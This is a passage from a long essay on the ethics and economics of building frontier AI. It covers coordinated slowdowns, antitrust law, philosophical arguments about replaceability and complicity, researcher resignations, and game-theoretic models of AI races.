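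He thinks a delay of a few years would be very valuable, because researchers could make the easiest improvements in safety first. He therefore prefers a series of checks with standards that a developer can meet, more like a safety framework than a single pause. Besides the lives lost because of a delay, he counts the danger that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. On his rough figures, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He criticises people who would keep the restrictions until someone could formally prove that AI was safe, since by then each further year might be removing very little risk.

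Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. One way to enforce a worldwide limit is to put all frontier development into a single project, and another is for one country to become strong enough to force the rest to comply. Either might leave a few people in control of superintelligence. Looking for secret research on algorithms could also require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. A company that drops out on its own creates none of these dangers, because they come from applying the limit to everyone, which is also what makes it effective.

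A badly designed agreement could do other harm. Democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian states, or a clumsy early attempt might turn the public against later ones. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving while developers hold back, creating an "overhang" that makes AI advance in one large jump when the limit ends. Carlsmith still thinks governments should work hard to be able to slow AI down. He does not want safety researchers to drop technical work for campaigning, because the time gained is of little use unless somebody uses it to make AI safer.

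### Waiting for someone else

If a developer has to slow down only once its rivals do, each company can truthfully say it is ready while it waits for another to begin, and nobody slows down. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, a worry those competitors could also have raised about OpenAI.

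Supporters can reply that only the duty to slow down depends on others doing the same. A developer can begin today to work for a common rule, give evaluators access and publish the limits it would accept. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in an assurance game. If every company assumes that the others will race, they will all race, which will seem to confirm the assumption. A credible sign that one company is willing to slow down can change what the others expect, and therefore what they do.

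A company that promises to "slow down if others do" remains free to decide that the others have not done enough. It could instead promise to observe a 60-day wait from a fixed date, once four named rivals have signed the same terms and independent evaluators are in place. All the companies would then start together, so none would have to go first. The evaluators would still have to catch anyone who broke the terms later, but the company could no longer use a vague suspicion of its rivals as an excuse for inaction.

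By this standard, the existing offers are mixed. The Charter at least suggests a trigger, though OpenAI decides when it applies. The statement by Altman and Brockman has none. Amodei names a number of days and wants a law to impose them, but Anthropic's own 14-day trial wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposes. One would expect that gap either from a sincere company afraid of falling behind or from one that mainly wants to look responsible. Anthropic's response when a legislature offers a binding version would be better evidence, since a company that wanted a common limit would support a workable bill even if the bill cost it money.

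### Antitrust law

Even if the companies trusted one another enough to agree, the agreement itself might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, including bare promises by competitors to produce less, as illegal "per se", without this weighing.

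A court could see a joint promise to slow down as a promise to produce less. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' society, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and that the engineers could not decide for themselves that it was too dangerous.

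The companies might do better to share the cost of safety research but set their timetables separately. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view that very differently from a promise to slow down together. An existing law on joint research gives them only partial protection. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the government had not replaced them by July 2026.

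Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote to his September essay, where he suggested that governments could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. Four plaintiffs then sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, claiming that the proposal and the responses to it amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *Standart*, which cites Politico. The claim may be hard to prove, because companies can behave alike without having agreed to. But a conditional promise is still legally awkward, because announcing that you will slow down if your competitors do is very close to inviting them to agree.

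Nick Rowley, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, worries that AI could escape human control. He argues that private deals between companies make this more likely, and he wants the government to set the rules openly.

A waiver would solve the legal problem, but it has met resistance in Washington. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear that even the narrow version Amodei wants would strengthen the largest developers. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

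Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to asking for legislation. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. It limited that protection in 1990, in a case about Washington lawyers for poor defendants who had agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The lawyers were free to campaign for higher fees, but not to stop work together to get them. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a 60-day wait, but they would take a serious risk if they jointly stopped training until Congress required one.

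The antitrust problem is therefore a stronger objection to standards that developers agree on among themselves, as Altman and Brockman propose, than to a law like Amodei's. Under such a law, no company would need a competitor's promise before slowing down.

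## Whether it is an excuse that someone else would build it

Until a law like that exists, a developer that keeps building can say that someone else would do it anyway. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that if someone else would otherwise have done a harmful act, the act changes little or the person who does it has an excuse.

An act can be wrong even if it changes little. A looter who takes a television from a shop is a thief, even if other looters would have taken it by morning. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether it matters morally that someone else would have done the same thing, often using the example of a scientist offered a job at a weapons laboratory.

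### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave the best-known version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

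A utilitarian judges an act by how much happiness it produces for everyone, so he should tell George to take the job. George's children would be better off and the weapons would arrive a little later. Williams thinks that answer is clearly wrong.

Williams objects to negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, the other chemist's zeal is a reason for George to work on weapons, and what George does with his life depends on other people's plans. Williams calls this an attack on integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and Williams thinks it is absurd to ask him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences. His objection is not that George would feel guilty, since a utilitarian could count the guilt among the consequences.

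Williams did not think that convictions always outweigh consequences. In his companion case, Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he thinks Jim has to take seriously the difference between killing someone himself and refusing, with the result that Pedro kills. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative.

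The same is true of a developer that quits. If its rivals then cause a catastrophe, they cannot say that its departure left them no choice. So even if Karnofsky is right that quitting would do more harm than good, it doesn't follow that Anthropic has a duty to build.

Williams's argument is less help in deciding whether building is wrong. It defends people who refuse, and it depends on George hating the work. An engineer who has long wanted to build AI, and who thinks it will cure diseases, betrays no conviction by joining. A company that shares Carlsmith's view that a wiser world would not allow any of this is closer to George's position, because it is letting its least careful rivals decide what it does. It might prefer to compare itself to Jim, who can justify doing something terrible because many lives depend on it. But it is less certain of the consequences than Jim, who can see the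 villagers and knows what Pedro is about to do, because it has to predict how several companies will behave over several years.

### What a refusal can change

Appeals to integrity don't persuade people who care mainly about consequences. Jonathan Glover tries to answer them on their own terms in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He points out that "someone else will" would excuse almost anything, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only the consequences matter.

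Glover argues that a small share of a harm counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero, so people can't excuse an act by saying it makes too little difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, so one bandit proposes that they each take a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry as before, although no villager would notice what any one bandit took.

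Engineers at large companies could use the bandits' method. Suppose a thousand engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each adds a thousandth of a point on average. At the earlier figure of about 82 million expected deaths per percentage point, that seemingly negligible share is about 82,000 expected deaths.

The beans example doesn't settle George's case, because if he refuses the job, someone else will do his share. For cases like this, Glover looks at the side effects. George could do something useful elsewhere, while his replacement may not care whether his work is useful. Taking the job would make weapons research look more respectable to colleagues who trust George's judgement. Refusing on principle would make it look slightly less respectable, and would let him campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the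 job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine that sort of dishonesty to one part of their lives.

These effects can also be tiny. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no chance of other work, and admits that the side effects may not outweigh his reasons for taking the job. If Bertrand Russell had refused such a job, it would have been news. On this account the excuse works better for a junior engineer than for a famous company, because the company's departure would be public and have effects of its own. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects the next person's, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Similarly, one resignation may make the next one easier even if it achieves nothing else.

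According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's paper also raises the worry that people would use no-difference arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the idea of keeping such arguments secret from most people. AI companies can no longer keep theirs secret because they have published them.

### Harms that several people ensure

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

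Frontier developers are more like the gunmen than like George and his rival. Only one of those two would hold the job, but several companies are building frontier AI at once. If a catastrophe would be prevented if they all stopped, then under Parfit's principle none of them is excused by the fact that the others are building it too.

But another of Parfit's cases helps the companies. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and the weight of four people on a platform can lift them out. Three are already there. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you alone can save ten people somewhere else. If you counted your share of the rescue as 25 lives saved, you would stay. Parfit says you should save the ten, because the miners will be safe without you. So what you should do depends heavily on what other people will do. A developer that adds another dangerous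 system is like a gunman, unless its entry lowers the total risk, which makes it more like the person who leaves to save the ten.

William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), which defends taking a highly paid job in order to give much of the money away. He considered the objection that some of these jobs do harm, and replied that most of the harm will happen anyway if the employer would otherwise hire someone equally able. He judged taking a job by the difference between what you would do in it and what your replacement would do. The same comparison applies to jobs that do good, so someone who takes a job at a charity cannot claim credit for all the good she does there.

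Suppose an engineer would speed up a company's next model by ten days over a year, and the runner-up for her job would speed it up by eight. On MacAskill's view, she is responsible for the two-day difference. But AI companies compete fiercely for researchers and pay them very well, which they would be unlikely to do if the runner-up were nearly as good. A company short of talent may also hire both, in which case she displaces nobody. The best engineers therefore have the weakest claim to the excuse. The same subtraction applies to the good that safety researchers do, though many of them overlook it.

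MacAskill did not intend a general licence to take harmful jobs. In 2017 he and Benjamin Todd, his co-founder at 80,000 Hours, advised people in nearly all cases not to take seriously harmful jobs for the sake of a greater good.

### Taking part in someone else's wrong

All this assumes that responsibility depends at least partly on the difference a person makes. Christopher Kutz rejects that assumption in *Complicity* (2000). Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that one contributes to or takes part in but does not carry out alone. Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft were involved that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, yet each took part in destroying the city. Kutz thinks people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally join in doing it, even if the result would have been the same without them.

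An engineer who helps to train a frontier model clearly takes part in a common project. On Kutz's account, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the company would have hired someone else, because her accountability doesn't depend on whether she was needed. A safety researcher may say that she is taking part in a different project, but if her work lets the company release a model it would otherwise have held back, she is helping with the release too. Kutz's principle doesn't determine whether the project is wrong, and if the company's decision to build is justified, the engineer and the researcher are both taking part in something justified.

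Kutz's account fits the companies less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors with no shared plan to endanger everyone. Kutz himself finds his principle harder to apply to uncoordinated harms, such as pollution from millions of cars. Parfit's idea of acts that together do harm explains the companies' responsibility better, because it doesn't require a common purpose.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly someone contributes to it, how much the contribution matters and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if the wrong would probably have happened without it, as long as it might have been essential. This test fits AI research, where nobody knows in advance whose idea will make the next model work.

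By these measures, a researcher who designs the main training run contributes more than one who looks for dangerous behaviour in the finished model, and both contribute more than the company's accountant. All three know about the danger, because their employer publishes warnings about it. A company can also be complicit in what its rivals do. If they copy its methods, for example, it contributes to their systems even if it deplores how they use them.

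Lepora, a doctor, had worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book discusses the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had organised the killings controlled the camps and took a share of the aid. The organisation's French section left, and other sections stayed longer because the refugees still needed doctors. Lepora and Goodin think that aid workers in such a place can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to stay.

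### Permission with duties attached

Their conclusion resembles what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, which permits someone to do what would normally wrong another person if that is the only way to prevent a much greater harm. Joel Feinberg described a mild example in 1978. A hiker in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone thinks he may do this but owes the owner for the furniture.

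The harm prevented has to be much greater than the harm done. Many people would turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, but few would kill four to save five. A careful company can meet the break-even condition, meaning that its entry lowers the total risk, and still fail this test. In the earlier illustration, entry cuts the total risk from 30% to 28.5%. The company removes 7.5 percentage points of risk by sometimes finishing before its rivals, but adds 3.75 points of its own and another 2.25 by making the rivals hurry. It does six points of harm to prevent 7.5, the same ratio as killing four to save five.

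Defenders have a good answer to this. The person on the other tram track is not one of the five, whereas an AI company largely endangers the same people it protects. If its estimates are right, nearly everyone's chance of dying goes down a little. That seems to justify a smaller margin, although the public still has not consented.

The hiker's claim is weaker if he set out after hearing the forecast, because he is partly responsible for his emergency. Similarly, a company that helped start the race, or sped it up, can't treat its rivals' haste as something it had no part in causing.

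A hiker who is justified in sheltering from a storm in someone else's cabin still must not burn the piano for warmth if burning the chairs would be enough. He should also leave his name and go home when the storm is over. A developer that defends its work as the lesser evil has similar duties. It should minimise the harm by building only what its purpose requires. If that purpose is to study dangerous models and influence rivals, a product that mainly brings in money needs a separate argument, perhaps that the company could not otherwise afford the research.

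A developer should also be candid about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few weapons manufacturers have been as frank. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who said that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and admit their fears only in private. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ gives a long extract from Coxon's statement in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. If Coxon is right, those people are breaching their duty of candour, even if they are right to build.

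A company whose excuse depends on what its rivals will do still has a duty to look for a way out of that situation. It has a reason to change what they will do, and to notice if their plans have already changed.

### When every developer gives the same excuse

Outsiders often ask why people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the risks. He said that people at Anthropic understand the risks well, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first.

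The trouble with this reasoning is that several companies can use it about one another. Altman told Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Some of OpenAI's staff later decided that they could not leave the matter to OpenAI. They left to start Anthropic in 2021, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Each new developer can cite the existing ones as its reason for building, and later developers can then cite it as theirs.

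Glover thinks that asking what would happen if everyone reasoned this way is a weaker reply than it seems. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says that a fair version of the question has to describe the whole situation. For the weapons scientist, the question would be what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing much would change, which is what the scientist said in the first place. A version that leaves out what others will do can lead to disastrous advice. One example is that a country should disarm because the world would be safer if all countries did, even though its neighbour would then invade.

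The objection is stronger when the "someone else" is another developer with the same excuse. Suppose there are four developers, three of whom would stop if the others did, and would otherwise build superintelligence in 2029. The fourth will never stop but, without the others' work to copy, would not build it until 2031. Each of the three can truthfully say that the danger would arrive in 2029 even if it alone stopped. Together, though, they bring the danger forward by two years, which they cannot blame on the fourth.

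The best reply for the companies is that the fourth developer exists, since, as Carlsmith says, some competitors intend to charge ahead regardless, and the companies can't coordinate with them. But such a rival excuses the others only for the harm it would have done without them, and only from the date when it would have done it, so a rival that is many years behind excuses very little.

None of the three can solve the problem by stopping alone, since the other two would still build in 2029. They owe the public a serious attempt to stop together. A developer therefore has to find out which of its rivals are like the fourth, but it is a poor judge of this because thinking badly of them gives it a reason to carry on. Coxon described to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, what sometimes feels like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

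### Joining a company that may do harm

A company has some influence over its rivals, but an engineer has almost none. She did not start the race to build frontier AI and cannot stop it, but she still has to decide whether to take part.

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic mainly to help write Claude's constitution, which he considers an unprecedented philosophical and technical task that suits his background. He also wanted to see how frontier developers work, after years of writing about them from a distance. He acknowledges that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore such a document, in which case writing it well won't help much.

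He judges that Anthropic does more good than harm, but his decision doesn't depend on that. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. But a particular person's work can have an opposite effect large enough to outweigh this. An engineer who gets a reckless company to test its models properly might do more good there than she could at a careful one, which would have tested its models without her.

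Joining could still be wrong even if it has a good result, because a good result doesn't answer every objection to taking part. Carlsmith doesn't work through this question in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including a few at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, are doing the right thing. He accepts that his conclusion depends on this intuition being reliable, which one might doubt because most people think well of their friends' careers. Lepora and Goodin's account supports his conclusion better. A safety researcher, unlike one who trains the models, can contribute relatively little to the dangerous part of the work and share little of its purpose while preventing some of the harm.

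Joining also has less obvious downsides. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may do harm by hiring so many safety researchers, partly because this encourages them to think alike, and he accepts that he is making this worse. He worries that his views will drift towards those of his colleagues and that the public will take his move as an endorsement. Before he started, he negotiated his freedom to write. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he may write about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement stops him from saying what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

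### Holding the company's shares

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, so employees lose money when safety costs the company money. If an engineer holds $5 million in shares and recommends a delay that lowers the company's value by 2%, she loses $100,000. The temptation not to recommend the delay grows when she can sell her shares. ETV Bharat reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares on the stock market.

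A reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why someone whose work might show that a model was too dangerous to train should have a financial stake in training it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real. He planned to accept the shares for now because the money could go to charity, give him security, help his family and fund his own projects, though he might give them up later. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish. He also pointed out that if only the safety staff gave up their shares, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making the models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work.

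One of his new colleagues said he had never noticed his shares influencing him when he argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. He thought friends, status and the wish to stay in the inner circle influenced him much more. He may be right about those pressures, but not noticing an influence is weak evidence that it isn't there. He had also made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. That reduces what he personally stands to lose but doesn't remove the conflict, because a donor wants the gift to be large.

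Employees who hold shares may be more persuasive inside the company, where they can tell colleagues that they too will lose money if the company is cautious. Outside the company, the shares mostly make them less persuasive. Many people already think that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive, and a speaker who profits from the company's success has trouble convincing them otherwise.

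Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he no longer accepted the replaceability argument, and he left two months before any of his shares there vested. He still had OpenAI shares from his previous job, and at Stanford University in November 2026 a professor asked why he kept them. He agreed that it was "blood money" and said that he liked money. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he added that he would give the proceeds away if he thought it would change anything, which is the replaceability argument again.

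### Leaving

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, says that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it had a better reputation for safety. He resigned four months later, on 8 September, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

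He also objected to who was making the decision. He called accepting the race and entering its final stage an arrogant gamble, and said nobody should launch one from a private company's internal chat. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down and tell themselves it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

In Stanciuc's account, Coxon and Hubinger seem to have looked at the same facts and disagreed about whether the companies' reasoning was good enough to work under. But they also had different jobs. Coxon helped to create the capabilities he feared, while Hubinger's team tries to make them safe, so one could think that both men chose correctly. Coxon is no longer sure that he did. At Stanford he said he was not convinced that he was having more impact than if he had stayed and done safety research. He did not rule out returning to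 the industry, which would not necessarily mean returning to his old work.

If his old team replaced him within a few weeks, his departure did little to slow the training of Anthropic's models. But his announcement had more than 115 million views by the following day, and Sanders cited his concerns when he promised legislation. Glover's obscure chemist could never have had side effects like these, and few later resignations will have them, because the novelty wears off.

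Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks governments could slow AI down but lack the political will, and he doubts they will find it while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He left to help make the companies' work visible to outsiders, which he thought more useful than being one more careful person inside.

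People who leave one developer often join another. Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, as Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) recounts. He then joined Anthropic. A move like his takes a good researcher from a less careful company and helps a more careful one compete, so it makes sense to someone who accepts Anthropic's bet. Someone who thinks no company should build these systems would have to leave the industry, as Coxon did.

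The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice during the Second World War. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. So he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and arrived at its laboratory in Los Alamos early in 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their own project. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and by Christmas he was on his way back to Britain.

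Rotblat's colleagues finished the bomb without him. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he says that some scientists stayed because they were curious about whether it would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use what they made. The security authorities had let him go on condition that he did not tell colleagues his reasons, so his departure could not start one of Glover's spirals at Los Alamos. He had far more influence afterwards, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

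Rotblat had an advantage over Coxon and Benton, because his justification depended on one rival and he learned that it had stopped. AI developers have many rivals, and most are still building, so someone who joined because of the race may never get such clear news. She can decide in advance what would count as such news, for example a verified agreement among the leading companies or good evidence that the feared competitor is years behind. But she will probably depend on her employer for much of what she knows about the competition, and her employer has a reason to keep believing in it.

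## Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

An engineer who joins a careful company because she fears its rivals makes that company a stronger competitor, which gives the rivals a reason to hurry. In the break-even condition, d is the net amount by which an entrant raises the other developers' risk. Nobody has measured d, but researchers have tried to work out what it depends on by modelling races mathematically and, in one case, by paying people to play a simple race against each other.

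### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model needs only a few quantities:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (s) runs from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning total safety. It is also the chance that the winner's AI works without causing a disaster.
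- The number of teams is n.
- Enmity (e) is how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of precaution, s. The highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to precautions. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

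Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Every team then picks the same level of safety and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains about ε × s × e/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

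s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams because a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, and so has less to fear from its own carelessness.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, so that a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, they produce these risks:

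| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first column, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33%, although that team is no more reckless by nature than the other two. Hostility between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. With five ignorant teams, reducing hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

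Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and it drops them when the second team is close behind. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, but it is not always safer for each team to know only its own capability than for all of them to be public.

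Adding teams to the race can reduce the risk. If skill matters a lot (μ = 5), hostility is moderate (e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and they seldom win against a larger number of competitors.

Every team in the model is equally willing to cut corners, so we can't use it to test Anthropic's claim to be different. But the model does give reason to think that an entrant can do harm without behaving badly. The entrant adds a team to the race, and probably adds hostility if its founders left a rival they distrusted. It may also add information, since a company that publishes its AI models' performance shows competitors how close they are.

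### What makes cooperation easier

The teams in that model cannot make agreements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when companies could agree to be careful. They note that drug companies also profit from being first, yet don't race to sell untested pills. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

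They identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

1. It is confident that the others will cooperate.
2. It expects to gain a lot if everyone is careful.
3. It would lose little if it were careful and the others were not.
4. It would gain little by being careless while the others were careful.
5. It expects to do badly if nobody is careful.

A trustworthy entrant helps with the first of these. But it also has to be competitive, and Askell and colleagues think cooperation is harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because each then gains more by not cooperating. The entrant is also one more company the others have to trust.

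On this account, openness about a company's intentions and actions helps to build trust. The economist Li Gan mentions another 2026 model, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. These results can all be right, including the finding that information is dangerous, because companies trying to keep an agreement need to see what the others are doing, while companies that are simply racing become more dangerous when they can see how close the others are. An entrant that publishes its results before any agreement exists may therefore make the race more dangerous without helping companies to slow down.

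Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that it might not, because companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make that true.

### What another developer adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of extra companies. In the model, three identical developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Faster research ends the period sooner, which leaves less time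 for safety knowledge to build up. A company that gets to the end early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

The model measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if it would lower the industry's total H by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience, 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and the remaining 0.075 or so comes from competition for the prize. Under a rule that bound all three companies, the month would be worth accepting for a reduction of just 0.0025, because one of them gets the prize however long they all take.

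| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75.0% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three race, each with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

If the companies follow a common rule on speed and spend 25% on safety, the risk is 4.1%. Requiring the same spending without the speed rule lowers the risk only to 53.6%, partly because the companies take computing power away from their customers and race harder.

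The 75% starting risk is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusts the pull of the prize until three racing companies choose to spend 50% on research. The model shows how the risk changes when the rules or the number of companies change. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the risk starts at 75%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no prize would lead the companies to choose 50%. The benefit of waiting also depends on safety researchers learning steadily. If they learned nothing, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

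The common rule is also more extreme than it sounds, because the companies would use less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability. They would still finish in under six years because the model assumes that available computing power doubles every six months. Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not an estimate.

The closest thing to a careful entrant in this model is a company that alone keeps to the slow pace. Its two rivals then cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk is 57%. That is much lower than with three companies racing, but about the same as the 53% for two companies racing with no third company. The comparison is rough, because the model divides the danger differently when the number of companies changes. So a very slow entrant has little effect on the risk, while an entrant that keeps up with the others makes everyone faster.

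Anthropic would rightly object that the model leaves out its main reasons for entering. In the model, no company copies another's safety practices, and a careful company that finishes first does nothing to make later systems less dangerous. But the model also leaves out some ways a company can speed up a rival, such as giving it new methods to copy.

### People in a simulated race

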